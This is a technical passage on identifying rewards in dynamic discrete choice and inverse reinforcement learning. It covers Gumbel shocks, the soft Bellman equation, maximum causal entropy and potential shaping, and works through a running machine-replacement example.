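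The calculation assumes that each owner's rate stays constant while the machine is worn. If running costs fell after the first period, the same three numbers could come from identical owners. Kasahara and Shimotsu (2009), in *Nonparametric Identification of Finite Mixture Models of Dynamic Discrete Choices*, give more general conditions. In a simple case in which all types face the same transition probabilities, three periods are enough, provided that the recorded covariates take at least as many values as there are types and that changes in them shift the types' choice probabilities in sufficiently different ways. If past actions also affect current choices directly, they require at least six periods, and the process must be first-order Markov and stationary, meaning that its probabilities don't change over time.

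These requirements are easy to meet with a firm's maintenance log but hard to meet with a two-wave household survey. The assumption that types are permanent may be harder to accept. For example, an owner who takes on a large contract might replace equipment sooner for a few years and then return to the earlier pattern.

### Hidden states that change

Hu and Shum (2008), in *Nonparametric Identification of Dynamic Models with Unobserved State Variables*, describe an estimator by Arcidiacono and Miller that allows for this kind of change. It assumes that the hidden state takes a few values and moves between them with fixed probabilities that the agent's actions don't influence. This would suit the owner's contracts, but not a hidden fault that replacement removes. The record also has to follow the same owners long enough to show how persistent the hidden state is and how it affects choices.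 Connault's hidden Rust models have a similar structure. The agent knows a discrete state that the observer doesn't, and the remaining shocks are independent and Gumbel, so the softmax rule still holds given the hidden state.

Hu and Shum study a hidden state that can vary continuously and respond to past actions. They suggest that in Rust's application it could be the superintendent's health, the weather or the condition of the roads. Their method needs five consecutive periods of data, or four if the process is stationary. It recovers the choice probabilities given both the recorded and hidden states, along with the joint transition probabilities of the two. The analyst still has to infer the rewards from these probabilities.

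The argument is easiest to follow when the hidden state takes only a few values. With the records in the current and previous periods held fixed, a table can show how the record from the period before those predicts next period's record. The earlier record can predict the later one only through the hidden state, so the table is a product of three matrices: one links the past to the hidden state, one weights each hidden state by how well it accounts for the current record, and one links the hidden state to the future. Hu and Shum combine four such tables, for different current and previous records, to cancel the matrix that involves the past. The eigenvectors of the resulting matrix are the distributions of next period's record, one for each hidden state.

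This works only if last period's hidden state affects the current record only through the current hidden state and last period's record. Different distributions of the hidden state must also lead to different distributions of next period's record. The machine data would fail this second requirement if the hidden state were a continuous measure of the component's condition, because a record of new or worn and keep or replace has too few values to distinguish all the distributions of a continuous variable. Hu and Shum warn that such models may not be identified without further assumptions. An hour meter on the machine would help if its readings depended on the hidden condition.

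### Stronger assumptions in place of longer records

Magnac and Thesmar examine how much an analyst can learn from a short record when a permanent type affects payoffs. In their model, agents of two types choose between two actions, one of which ends the decision process and has a known payoff of zero. The types' initial proportions don't depend on the recorded state. With two periods of data, an analyst who knows the shock distribution, the discount factor and the types' shares can still assign one type nearly any choice probabilities, adjust the other type's to match the observed averages, and find rewards that fit both.

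They then add two restrictions that many applied papers use. Type must add the same constant to the payoff in every recorded state, and it must stop affecting payoffs from some period onwards. Under these restrictions, three periods of data and some technical conditions identify the rewards in the first two periods, given the shock distribution, the discount factor and the types' shares. Two exclusion restrictions, which require certain values to be equal in different recorded states, can identify the discount factor and the shares as well.

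The restrictions that reduce the data needed may be false. The two types of machine owner, for example, violate the restriction that type only adds a constant to the payoff. If replacement costs both types the same, the quick replacer's payoff from keeping a machine is 0.62 higher than the slow replacer's when the machine is new, and 1.52 lower when it is worn. An analyst who imposed a constant difference would get the rewards of both types wrong. The restriction that type eventually stops mattering is more plausible for, say, schooling decisions than for machines, since owners don't obviously become alike with time.

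Bayesian simulation mainly addresses the computational problem. Imai, Jain and Ching, and separately Norets, developed methods that treat the hidden variables as unknowns alongside the parameters. The computer repeatedly draws values for both in proportion to how well they agree with the data and the analyst's prior beliefs, so it doesn't have to integrate over every possible path of the shocks. Rawat and Rust explain that the computer can update its approximation to Q during the same simulation, instead of solving the whole dynamic problem for each draw. The shocks can then be correlated over time and need not be Gumbel. A non-Bayesian alternative by Reich integrates over the shocks recursively, but Rawat and Rust consider such methods still burdensome.

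These methods require a prior and a parametric model of how the hidden variable evolves and enters the payoff. To learn how persistent a shock is, the analyst still has to observe the same agents repeatedly. A simulation will produce an estimate of persistence even from a single cross-section of owners, but the functional form and the prior will largely determine it. The analyst can check the prior's influence by running the estimation again with a different one. If the estimate changes with the prior, it depends little on the data.

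## Choosing the Gumbel distribution for the shocks

After additivity and conditional independence, the agent's problem each period is to pick the largest of the sums Q(s,a) + ε(a). The observer still can't turn a choice share into a difference in Q, or calculate V, without a distribution for the shocks. Economists generally use independent Gumbel shocks, one for each action. The chance that a shock is at most x is then

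F(x) = exp(−exp(−(x − δ)/σ)),

where δ sets the location and σ, the shock scale, sets the spread. (Kang leaves out one of the two exponentials when defining this function, though his proofs use the correct form.) The mean is δ + γσ, where γ is Euler's constant, about 0.577, so shocks with a mean of zero have δ = −0.577σ. Their standard deviation is about 1.28σ. The distribution leans to the right: with σ = 1 and a mean of zero, 5% of shocks exceed 2.39 and 5% fall below −1.67. With only two actions the skew cancels, because the difference between two such shocks has the symmetric logistic distribution, the 1/(1 + e^(−x)) of the workload example.

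Researchers choose the Gumbel distribution mainly because it is mathematically convenient. Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, remark that nobody has given a clear economic or psychological reason why the shocks should be Gumbel. A partial reason from statistical theory is that the largest of many independent draws from a normal distribution, suitably rescaled, is approximately Gumbel. This reason would apply if an owner had many unrecorded ways of replacing a machine and took the best of them, but not if the shock adds up several influences, such as the service bays and drivers' reports in Rust's garage.

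### The maximum of Gumbel variables

Each sum Q(s,a) + ε(a) is a Gumbel variable with scale σ and location ν(a) = Q(s,a) + δ. The largest sum is at most x only if every sum is at most x. Since the shocks are independent, the observer can multiply the probabilities:

Pr[max ≤ x] = Πₐ exp(−exp(−(x − ν(a))/σ)) = exp(−S exp(−x/σ)), where S = Σₐ exp(ν(a)/σ).

Writing S as exp((σ log S)/σ) turns the right-hand side into exp(−exp(−(x − σ log S)/σ)). This is the Gumbel distribution again, with the same scale and with location σ log S. Its mean is σ log S + γσ. If the shocks average zero, δ and γσ cancel, which leaves

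V(s) = σ log Σₐ exp(Q(s,a)/σ).

This is the log-sum formula for the state value. If σ = 1 and a new machine has action values of 2.197 for keeping and 0 for replacing, the exponentials are 9 and 1, so V is log 10, or 2.303. An owner who always kept the machine would get 2.197 on average, and the option to replace it when the shocks favour replacement adds the other 0.105. The log-sum always lies between the largest Q and the largest Q plus σ times the logarithm of the number of actions. It reaches the upper limit when all the actions have the same Q, as they do for worn machines in the example.

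The choice probabilities come from the same calculation. The density for action a having a total of x while every other total is lower is

(1/σ) exp(ν(a)/σ) exp(−x/σ) exp(−S exp(−x/σ)).

The density of the maximum itself is the same expression with S in place of exp(ν(a)/σ). So whatever the value of the maximum, the chance that action a attains it is exp(ν(a)/σ)/S. The location δ cancels, and

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/σ) / Σ_b exp(Q(s,b)/σ).

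This is the softmax rule. For the new machine it gives 9/10 and 1/10, the recorded shares.

The derivation also yields the average shock of the action that the agent chooses. Because the chance that a wins doesn't depend on x, the winning total has the same distribution whichever action wins, and its mean is always V(s). The average shock of a chosen action must therefore make up the difference between V(s) and Q(s,a):

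E[ε(a) | a chosen in s] = V(s) − Q(s,a) = −σ log π(a|s).

Owners who keep a new machine have an average keeping shock of 0.105, and those who replace it have an average replacement shock of 2.303. The replacement shock is larger because a rarely chosen action is usually the best option only when its shock is large. Both groups have an average total of 2.303, so the minority who replace do as well on average as the majority who keep.

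### The soft Bellman equation

Putting the log-sum into the definition of Q gives

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + β Σₛ' p(s'|s,a) σ log Σₐ' exp(Q(s',a')/σ).

This is the soft Bellman equation, which is the ordinary one with a log-sum in place of the maximum. It too has exactly one solution. If two guesses for Q differ by at most d for every state and action, their values of exp(Q/σ) differ by a factor of at most exp(d/σ), and so do the sums of those values over actions. Taking the logarithm and multiplying by σ brings the difference back to at most d. Averaging over next states can't increase it, and discounting reduces it to at most βd. As with the ordinary equation, repeating the step brings every guess closer to the same solution.

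In the first section, keeping a new machine costs 0, keeping a worn one costs 1 and replacing either costs 2. With these costs, adding Gumbel shocks of scale σ = 1 raises the value of having a new machine from −6.21 to −2.57 and that of having a worn one from −7.59 to −3.57, because the owner can take advantage of favourable shocks in every future period. Owners replace 17.5% of new machines and 47.5% of worn ones. If σ is only 0.1, they replace 91% of worn machines and about one new machine in a million. As σ shrinks towards zero, the values and choices approach those of the ordinary Bellman equation, and as σ grows, all actions become equally likely.

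### The same rule from entropy

Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning gives the softmax rule without shocks. The agent chooses a probability q(a) for each action and receives the reward plus a bonus of σ times the entropy of those probabilities, H(q) = −Σₐ q(a) log q(a). Entropy measures how unpredictable a choice is, from zero when one action is certain to its maximum when all are equally likely.

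To find the agent's best probabilities in state s, let π be the softmax probabilities and V(s) the log-sum. The softmax rule implies that Q(s,a) = V(s) + σ log π(a|s). Substituting this into the agent's objective gives

Σₐ q(a) Q(s,a) + σ H(q) = V(s) − σ Σₐ q(a) log( q(a)/π(a|s) ).

The last sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of q from π, which is zero when the two are equal and positive otherwise. So the agent does best by choosing the softmax probabilities, which give it the log-sum. For the new machine, always keeping it gives 2.197, keeping it with probability 50% gives 1.792, and keeping it with probability 90% gives 2.303.

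An agent that receives this bonus every period, discounted like the reward, solves the same problem in each state, with next period's log-sums as the values of next period's states. Its Q therefore satisfies the soft Bellman equation. Since that equation has only one solution, this agent and the economists' agent have the same Q and the same choice probabilities.

The proof requires the weight on entropy to equal the shock scale, and the shocks to average zero. Only the first condition matters for behaviour, because giving every shock the same mean μ raises every state value by μ/(1 − β) without changing the choices. Sharma, Kitani and Groeger (2017), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Choice Probabilities*, use Gumbel shocks with δ = 0, so Euler's constant appears in their formula for V. With β = 0.9, the constant adds 5.77 to the value of both new and worn machines.

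Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, start further back, without a reward, and solve for the most random policy that matches the expert's features, such as how often it keeps a worn machine. Each matching condition contributes a Lagrange multiplier, a number that measures how strongly the condition restricts the policy. The solution is a softmax rule in which the multipliers are the weights of a reward linear in the features. Ziebart and colleagues work with a finite horizon and no discounting, but Rawat and Rust give the discounted version, which leads to the soft Bellman equation above. (Readers who compare the papers should know that Ziebart and colleagues use "softmax" for the log-sum and not for the choice rule.)

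Causal entropy counts only the randomness of each action, given what the agent has seen so far. This corrects the 2008 method, which maximised the entropy of the whole trajectory and so also counted the randomness of the transitions. Rawat and Rust explain that maximising trajectory entropy creates a bias towards risk. For example, a new machine has an even chance of becoming worn if it is kept, which has an entropy of 0.69, while a replaced machine is certain to be new. Maximising trajectory entropy would therefore add 0.69 to the appeal of keeping the machine for no good reason.

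The equivalence extends to estimation. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates* (Sanghvi, Usami et al., 2021) shows that Rust's estimation method and maximum causal entropy follow the same gradient when the reward is linear in the features, so matching features amounts to maximum likelihood. Linearity is less restrictive than it looks, because any reward is linear if each state-action pair has its own feature.

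### What the randomness might be

The same softmax probabilities can arise whether an agent's choices vary because of unrecorded payoffs or because of mistakes, but the effect of an intervention depends on which explanation is right. Suppose every owner of a new machine has to keep it this period. If the 10% who would have replaced their machines had good unrecorded reasons, the average payoff falls from 2.303 to 2.197. If they would have replaced them by mistake, the shocks aren't payoffs, so the average payoff without the intervention is 0.9 × 2.197 = 1.977, and the intervention raises it by 0.22.

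A taste for randomness gives the same total as unrecorded payoffs do. The expected shock of the chosen action, averaged over actions, is −σ Σₐ π(a|s) log π(a|s), which is σ times the entropy. For a new machine this is 0.325. A taste for randomness may be odd in a person, but some learning algorithms are designed to reward it. Rawat and Rust describe how Haarnoja and colleagues added an entropy bonus to a learning algorithm's objective so that it would keep trying every action. The recorded choices of an agent trained this way would reflect that built-in reward for randomness.

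Ziebart and colleagues don't need to attribute any such taste to the expert, because they use entropy to express the observer's caution. Choosing the most random policy that matches the expert's features requires the observer to assume the least beyond the data. They prove that this policy also has the smallest worst-case prediction error, measured by the logarithm of the probability it assigns to what happens. This is a good argument for using the policy to predict, but a weaker one for treating the multipliers as the expert's preferences, because they measure how strongly the matching conditions constrain the policy and would exist even if the expert had no reward.

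Their helicopter experiment shows the method can be useful even when the randomness is plain error. They took a controller designed to keep a simulated helicopter hovering, added noise to its actions, and recorded five flights of 100 steps each. A method that looks for a reward under which the demonstrations are optimal did poorly, since no such reward existed for these flights. The optimal controller under the maximum-entropy reward always did at least as well as the demonstrations on the true cost, and often better. This guarantee depends on the true cost being quadratic, as it was in the simulation, and doesn't mean the method recovered the true cost.

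The cost of information could also make choices look random. In Matějka and McKay's model, the agent doesn't know the payoffs of the actions and decides how much to find out before choosing. The cost is λ times the expected reduction in uncertainty, measured by entropy. This is roughly proportional to the number of yes-or-no questions that the agent has to ask. The best strategy leaves some uncertainty, and the probability of choosing action a when the payoffs are v is

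P⁰(a) exp(v(a)/λ) / Σ_b P⁰(b) exp(v(b)/λ),

where P⁰(a) is how often the agent chooses a on average, over everything that it initially thinks possible. If the actions look alike to the agent beforehand, the P⁰ terms are equal and cancel. This leaves the softmax rule, with the cost of information in place of the shock scale. Otherwise the agent leans towards whatever looked best at the outset.

The P⁰ terms can change the inference a good deal. Suppose that owners must inspect a machine to learn whether it is new or worn, know that 53% of machines are new, and treat each decision as a one-off. They keep 71% of machines overall, so keeping 71% of either type would imply no difference in payoffs between keeping and replacing that type. In units of λ, the payoff advantage of keeping is then 1.30 for new machines and −0.90 for worn ones. The plain softmax rule gives 2.20 and 0. The advantage is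 2.20 greater for new machines under both rules, but the plain rule implies that an owner with a worn machine is indifferent, while the rule with P⁰ terms implies that the owner would be better off replacing it. The one-off assumption matters because Matějka and McKay's agent chooses only once. Rawat and Rust point out that a dynamic version would have to include the agent's changing beliefs in the state.

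A poor fit to the softmax rule wouldn't rule out costly information either. *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues, 2020) shows that, for a fixed prior, choices under costly information can match any additive random utility model if the information cost takes a suitable form. To tell the explanations apart, an observer would need to see how the agent's choices change when its information or prior beliefs change.

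### Softmax choices with ordinary action values

Some methods use the softmax rule without the soft Bellman equation. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir combine prior knowledge with an expert's actions to get a probability distribution over rewards. According to Rawat and Rust, the likelihood in that paper applies the softmax rule to the ordinary Q, which is calculated with a maximum. This amounts to treating the randomness as optimisation error. The agent makes mistakes now but plans as if it would choose perfectly from the next period onwards.

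The two models agree in a one-off choice, because no later choices follow, but differ in a dynamic problem. With costs of 0, 1 and 2 and a scale of 1, owners replace 20.1% of new machines and 56.0% of worn ones under ordinary action values, compared with 17.5% and 47.5% under the soft Bellman equation.

The difference is larger in the other direction. Suppose the observer has the recorded shares and knows that a replacement costs 2 in both states. The soft model then implies that a worn machine costs 0.55 per period to run, while ordinary action values imply only 0.02. In the soft model, responding to shocks is worth 0.69 to the owner of a worn machine and only 0.105 to the owner of a new one, which narrows the gap between the two state values to 1.61. The ordinary model leaves out these gains, so the gap is 2.20. This larger gap makes replacement so attractive that the observer can explain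 why half the owners keep their worn machines only by inferring that those machines cost almost nothing to run. An observer who uses a softmax likelihood should therefore check which Q it contains before comparing the recovered rewards with other estimates.

Rawat and Rust prefer the soft version because it is internally consistent. It is also the natural choice if the randomness comes from unrecorded payoffs, since the agent knows these will recur. But an agent could fail to expect its own future mistakes, and overconfident people may be closer to that model.

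### Rewards in units of the shock scale

If all rewards and the shock scale double, every Q and V doubles, so Q/σ and the choice probabilities stay the same. Under the softmax rule, choices therefore identify action values and rewards only as multiples of σ. A 90/10 split implies a difference in action values of σ log 9, which is 2.20 if σ = 1 and 4.39 if σ = 2.

Setting σ to 1 only chooses a unit if σ is the same for everyone, but it can mislead an analyst who compares groups with different σ. Rust's estimated engine replacement costs of 11.7 for the newer buses and 10.1 for the 1975 buses may reflect a real difference. But if the true costs were equal, a shock scale 16% larger for the 1975 buses would produce the same estimates. The analyst can reduce the problem by comparing ratios, such as the running cost of a worn machine divided by the cost of replacing it. The scale cancels from the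 ratio within each group, so the ratios are comparable if both groups' rewards are measured from the same zero.

A scale that differs between states distorts the inferred rewards more, because the state values depend on it. Suppose σ is 2 for new machines and 1 for worn ones, and a replacement still costs 2 in both states. The value of a new machine is now 2 log 10 = 4.61 above the action value of replacing. The observer would infer that a worn machine earns 1.52 per period, whereas with a common scale of 1 they would infer that it costs 0.55. The assumption about new machines has changed the sign of the inferred reward for worn ones, and the observer can't tell from the recorded shares which scale is right.

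Prices can fix the unit if they vary. Suppose the manufacturer offers a $1,000 rebate for one period. The replacement rate for worn machines rises to 73% if σ is worth $1,000, but only to 62% if it is worth $2,000. An analyst who sees the response can therefore work out σ in dollars and express the other rewards in dollars too. If there were such rebates in both states, the analyst could also test whether the scale is the same in both.

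### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

Under the softmax rule, the ratio of any two choice probabilities is

π(a|s)/π(b|s) = exp( (Q(s,a) − Q(s,b))/σ ).

With Gumbel shocks, the ratio of two actions' choice probabilities depends only on the values of those two actions. Economists call this property the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Matějka and McKay recount that Luce derived the multinomial logit from it in 1959, taking it as a natural benchmark for choice, and that Debreu objected a year later that it gives the wrong answer when two options are duplicates.

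Half the owners of worn machines replace them. Suppose that, for one period only, a second dealer offers the same replacement machine on the same terms. Keeping and each of the two replacements now have equal action values, so the softmax rule gives each a probability of one third. The share of owners who keep their machines falls from 50% to 33%, although nobody has a new reason to replace one. This happens because the model treats buying from the second dealer as a different kind of action, with its own independent shock. The log-sum also rises from log 2 to log 3, or by 0.41, which implies that owners benefit from the second offer.

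If the second dealer is permanent, the model also counts the false benefit in future periods. Owners of worn machines use dealers more often than owners of new ones, so the benefit raises the value of a worn machine relative to a new one. With the rewards that fit the original shares, the odds of keeping a worn machine rather than buying from the first dealer rise from 1 to 1.31. The ratio formula still holds, but the action values in it have changed. Independence of irrelevant alternatives applies to choices at given action values, and adding an action that will remain available normally changes those values.

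The list of actions is therefore a substantive assumption. Splitting "replace" into separate actions by dealer or day of the week changes the inferred rewards unless the analyst allows for the duplication. Machine-learning researchers face the same difficulty when they divide a continuous action, such as a steering angle, into many small steps, because neighbouring angles are close substitutes.

Matějka and McKay's model avoids Debreu's objection, because an agent that knows from the start that two options have the same payoff ignores one of them. Adding an option can even make an existing one more likely to be chosen, by changing what the agent finds worth learning. No random utility model can produce this effect, whatever the distribution of its shocks, so observing it would be evidence for costly information.

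### Nested and normal shocks

A nested logit keeps the Gumbel distribution for each shock but allows shocks within a group to be correlated. The analyst would put the two dealers in one group and keeping in another. With σ = 1, the replacement group has the combined value

τ log( exp(Q₁/τ) + exp(Q₂/τ) ),

where Q₁ and Q₂ are the two dealers' action values and τ, between 0 and 1, measures how different the dealers are. At τ = 1 the model is the ordinary softmax, and 33% of owners keep their worn machines. At τ = 0.25 the figure is 46%, and as τ approaches zero it returns to 50%. The formulas remain explicit, so the soft Bellman equation needs only a nested log-sum. The price is another parameter to estimate, and the analyst has to decide the groups in advance. Actions within a group still obey the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

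Normal shocks allow any pattern of correlation, but they give no simple formula for the choice probabilities or the expected maximum. A computer has to approximate both by simulation or numerical integration, and with ten actions, each choice probability is a nine-dimensional integral. In a model with 90 states, like Rust's, the computer would have to approximate 90 expected maxima at each step towards solving the Bellman equation, and solve the equation again for every reward the analyst tries. Rawat and Rust call the Gumbel assumption restrictive, but say that it reduces computation dramatically.

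The trade-off is much milder with only two actions. The independence of irrelevant alternatives imposes no restriction without a third action, and the normal model needs only the standard normal distribution and density functions. If the difference between the shocks is normal with the same variance as in the Gumbel case, the recorded shares and a replacement cost of 2 imply that a worn machine costs 0.48 per period to run, compared with 0.55 under Gumbel shocks. In the machine owner's problem, the shape of the distribution matters far less than whether its scale is the same in both states.

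## Working back from choice probabilities to rewards

Under the assumptions so far, an agent's rewards determine its choice probabilities. The soft Bellman equation gives the action values, and the softmax rule turns them into probabilities. An observer working backwards can easily recover the differences between action values from the choice probabilities. But one number per state in the rewards remains undetermined, however many choices the observer records.

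### From choice shares to action values

Dividing the softmax probabilities of two actions and taking logarithms gives

Q(s,a) − Q(s,b) = σ log( π(a|s)/π(b|s) ).

With σ = 1, the value of keeping a new machine exceeds the value of replacing it by log(0.9/0.1) = 2.197. For a worn machine, the difference is log(0.5/0.5) = 0.

Economists call this step the Hotz–Miller inversion, after a 1993 paper by Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller. It doesn't require the Gumbel distribution. Magnac and Thesmar write Q(s,a) as Q(s,b) plus a function of the choice probabilities in state s. The distribution of the shocks alone determines that function. With two actions, the observer looks up the advantage x at which F(x) equals the share who keep. With more actions, each share depends on all the action values, so the observer has to solve several equations together.

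The solution is still unique. Suppose two sets of action values for the same state differ by more than a constant, and let M be the group of actions whose values rise most from the first set to the second. Any shocks that make an action in M best under the first set also make an action in M best under the second, because every action outside M gains less. If shocks can take any value, some also make an action outside M best under the first set but an action in M best under the second. The agent therefore chooses from M more often under the second set, so the two sets can't produce the same choice probabilities.

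The inversion also requires every action to have a positive probability. If no owner ever replaced a new machine, the formula would make the advantage of keeping it infinite.

### One missing number in every state

Adding 5 to both action values of a new machine wouldn't change its owners' choices, so we can't infer the level of the action values from the shares. The level wouldn't matter in a one-off choice, but it matters here because the value of having a new machine is part of the payoff of every action that might lead to one.

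The softmax rule implies that Q(s,a) = V(s) + σ log π(a|s). Substituting this into the definition of Q and rearranging gives

r(s,a) = σ log π(a|s) + V(s) − β Σₛ' p(s'|s,a) V(s').

Suppose the observer knows β, σ and the transition probabilities. Then V is the only unknown on the right-hand side, and the choice shares do not restrict it. The observer can choose any value of V for each state and obtain rewards that reproduce the recorded choices.

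A count gives the same answer. There are |S||A| rewards to find, where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. The probabilities in each state add up to one, so the data contain only |S|(|A| − 1) free numbers. The shortfall is |S|, or one per state. (Rawat and Rust count only |S|(|A| − 1) parameters in the reward, which is the number left after fixing one reward in each state. They also describe the result as having more equations than unknowns, when it is the other way round.)

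The machine example has four rewards but only two free choice shares, so two more numbers are needed to determine the rewards. The table gives the rewards for four choices of V, with σ = 1 and β = 0.9.

| V(new) | V(worn) | Keep new | Replace new | Keep worn | Replace worn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.11 | −2.30 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 3.03 | 1.42 | 0.92 | −2.00 | −0.55 | −2.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 5.39 | −1.30 | −0.69 | −9.69 |
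| 0 | 10 | −4.61 | −2.30 | 0.31 | 9.31 |

In every row, owners replace 10% of new machines and 50% of worn ones. The row with V(new) = 3.03 comes from the assumption in earlier sections that a replacement costs 2 in both states. When V(new) is 10 and V(worn) is 0, owners pay a lot to replace a worn machine because a new one is so valuable. When the two values are swapped, owners prefer a worn machine, but half of those who have one still replace it because they receive 9.31 for doing so.

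An observer can't tell from the shares whether owners prefer new machines or worn ones, even though owners of worn machines choose between the two every period. Their choice also depends on the cost of replacing the old machine and the cost of running it. If a new machine is worth more to them than the observer thought, a higher replacement cost would explain the same choices.

### Potential shaping

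The rewards in the table are all related in the same way. Take any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and define a new reward

r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + Φ(s) − β E[Φ(s')|s,a].

This change is called potential shaping, a name that Rawat and Rust trace to Ng and colleagues in 1999. For fixed β, transition probabilities and shock distribution, two reward functions give the same choice probabilities exactly when they differ by potential shaping.

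Suppose that r' is a shaped version of r, and let Q and V be the action and state values under r. Try Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) + Φ(s) as the solution for r'. Adding the same number to every action value in a state adds that number to the log-sum, so V'(s) = V(s) + Φ(s). The right-hand side of the soft Bellman equation for r' is then

r(s,a) + Φ(s) − β E[Φ(s')|s,a] + β E[V(s') + Φ(s')|s,a] = Q(s,a) + Φ(s).

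This equals Q'(s,a), so Q' is the equation's only solution. Since Q' and Q differ by the same amount for every action in a state, the softmax rule gives the same choice probabilities for both.

Now suppose that r and r' give the same choice probabilities π. The softmax rule implies that Q(s,a) = V(s) + σ log π(a|s) and that Q'(s,a) = V'(s) + σ log π(a|s). Subtracting one from the other, Q'(s,a) − Q(s,a) = V'(s) − V(s) for every action. Call this difference Φ(s). Each reward equals its action value minus the discounted expected state value that follows, so

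r'(s,a) − r(s,a) = Φ(s) − β E[Φ(s')|s,a].

The proof also works for other known shock distributions, because the Hotz–Miller inversion still determines the differences between action values, and these differences determine V(s) − Q(s,a) for each action a.

Shaping moves payoffs between periods without changing which plan is best. Over the first two periods, it adds Φ(s₀) − βΦ(s₁) and then β[Φ(s₁) − βΦ(s₂)] on average. The Φ(s₁) terms cancel, as do the terms for every later state, so only Φ(s₀) remains over an infinite horizon. Φ(s₀) is the same for every plan because the agent can't change the state it starts in.

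Different functions Φ always produce different rewards. If two of them gave the same reward, their difference D would satisfy D(s) = β E[D(s')|s,a] for every s and a. The largest absolute value of D would then be at most β times itself, so D would have to be zero. There are therefore |S| missing numbers. One of them is fairly harmless because it changes only the general level of the rewards. For example, if Φ is 10 in both states, shaping adds 1 to every reward. The other |S| − 1 change the rewards relative to each other.

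The rewards in the first section that made every policy optimal were the zero reward plus potential shaping. With Gumbel shocks, the choice probabilities determine the σ log π(a|s) term of the reward, so rewards that produce the same choice probabilities can differ only by potential shaping.

Because of this cancellation, the data also determine the difference in total discounted reward between two plans that start in the same state and end in the same state after the same number of periods. For example, the owner of a worn machine could keep it this period and replace it next period, or replace it now and replace the new one next period as well. Both plans end with a new machine after two periods, so shaping adds the same amount to each. If a replacement costs 2, the total rewards, leaving the shocks aside, are −0.55 − 0.9 × 2 = −2.35 and −2 − 0.9 × 2 = −3.80, a difference of 1.45. If owners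 instead receive 9.31 for replacing a worn machine, the totals are 8.68 and 7.23, and the difference is again 1.45. An observer who knows β, the transition probabilities and the shock distribution can be sure of this difference without knowing any single reward.

The theorem compares rewards under the same transition probabilities. If machines start to wear out faster, the difference between two rewards in the table is no longer potential shaping, and the two rewards generally predict different choices.

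### The log-probability reward

Setting V to zero in every state leaves r(s,a) = σ log π(a|s), the top row of the table. This reward reproduces the data. If Q(s,a) = σ log π(a|s), the log-sum in each state is σ log Σₐ π(a|s) = σ log 1 = 0. All future values are then zero, so Q equals the reward and the softmax rule returns π.

Rawat and Rust call this a trivial estimator. An analyst can calculate it from the shares without knowing β or the transition probabilities. It perfectly fits every record in which all actions occur, so a perfect fit is not evidence that a reward is the true one.

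The log-probability reward equals Q(s,a) − V(s), which machine-learning researchers call the advantage of an action. For a new machine, the advantage of replacing is −2.30, so before the shocks, replacing is worth 2.30 less than the average value of being in that state. This figure includes the action's consequences for later periods, so an analyst who treats it as the current-period payoff confuses the price of a replacement with the overall merit of replacing.

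The mistake matters most for prediction. Under the log-probability reward, a new machine and a worn one are equally valuable, whatever the transition probabilities. An analyst using this reward, which only restates the owners' existing policy, would therefore predict that owners won't change their behaviour at all if machines start to wear out twice as fast.

### What economists proved about identification

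Rawat and Rust cite four works together for the claim that choice probabilities don't identify the reward: Hotz and Miller, Rust's 1994 handbook chapter, Ng and colleagues, and Magnac and Thesmar. *Identifying the Discount Factor* (Abbring and Daljord, 2016) likewise cites a lemma from Rust's chapter together with Proposition 2 of Magnac and Thesmar. These works are related, but not all of them prove the theorem above.

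According to Magnac and Thesmar, Rust stated the general result that dynamic discrete choice models are not identified. They set out to measure how far such models are from being identified. Their model has two periods. The agent knows the true transition probabilities, so the analyst can take them from the data. Shocks are additive and conditionally independent, with the same distribution in every state. The unknowns are the discount factor, the shock distribution, the first-period reward of each action and the second-period value of each action. The second-period values are separate unknowns because two periods of data are too few to split them into a reward and the value of what follows.

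Magnac and Thesmar then pick a reference action, whose payoffs the analyst takes as given. Their Proposition 2 says that exactly one set of first-period rewards for the other actions fits the data once the analyst has fixed

- the discount factor,
- the shock distribution,
- the reference action's first-period reward in every state, and
- the reference action's second-period value in every state.

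If the analyst fixes any of these differently, other rewards will fit the data equally well. The list therefore measures the degree of underidentification. Magnac and Thesmar add that the list would be longer if the discount factor or the shock distribution could vary with the state. In the previous section, letting the shock scale vary was enough to turn the running cost of a worn machine into a gain.

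The reference action's future value is easy to overlook. Suppose the data cover two periods, and the analyst knows that replacing a machine costs 2 in the first period. To infer the reward for keeping a worn machine, the analyst must also know how the value of replacing next period will depend on the machine's condition. If that value won't depend on condition, keeping a worn machine costs 0.55, as before. But suppose that next period dealers will give an allowance of 1 for trading in a new machine and nothing for a worn one. An owner who keeps a worn machine then gives up the chance of that allowance, so the same choice shares imply that keeping it pays 0.35.

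In a model with an infinite horizon and unchanging rewards, the analyst doesn't have to fix this future value separately, because the reference action's reward is the same function of the state in every period. So only one number per state is missing, while Magnac and Thesmar's two-period model lacks two sets of numbers for the reference action. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) later showed that each choice of V gives exactly one reward in the infinite-horizon model. Their result and the proof above both take the discount factor and the weight on entropy as given.

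Magnac and Thesmar also note that a known shock distribution is enough to identify the difference between the rewards of two actions in the same state when the choice is one-off, but not when it is dynamic. In the table, for example, the reward for keeping a worn machine minus the reward for replacing it is 0, 1.45, 9 or −9, depending on the row. Given the discount factor and the shock distribution, Magnac and Thesmar can identify the difference in value between taking some action now followed by the reference action next period, and taking the reference action in both periods. With replacement as the reference action, this difference is the 1.45 calculated earlier for worn machines and 2.92 for new ones.

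An analyst who doesn't know the discount factor can't identify even that. Magnac and Thesmar credit Charles Manski with observing that choice data can't distinguish any of these dynamic models from a static one. In the static model of the machines, owners care only about the current period. Their reward from keeping a machine is 2.20 higher than their reward from replacing it when the machine is new, and the two rewards are equal when it is worn. This model fits the shares as well as any row of the table.

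### What noisy choices add

If owners replaced 1% of new machines instead of 10%, the inferred advantage of keeping them would be 4.60 instead of 2.20. If there were no shocks and owners always chose optimally, their choices would reveal only which action they prefer. With shocks, the strength of the preference can also be inferred from the share of owners who depart from the usual choice, because that share measures how often a shock outweighs the preference.

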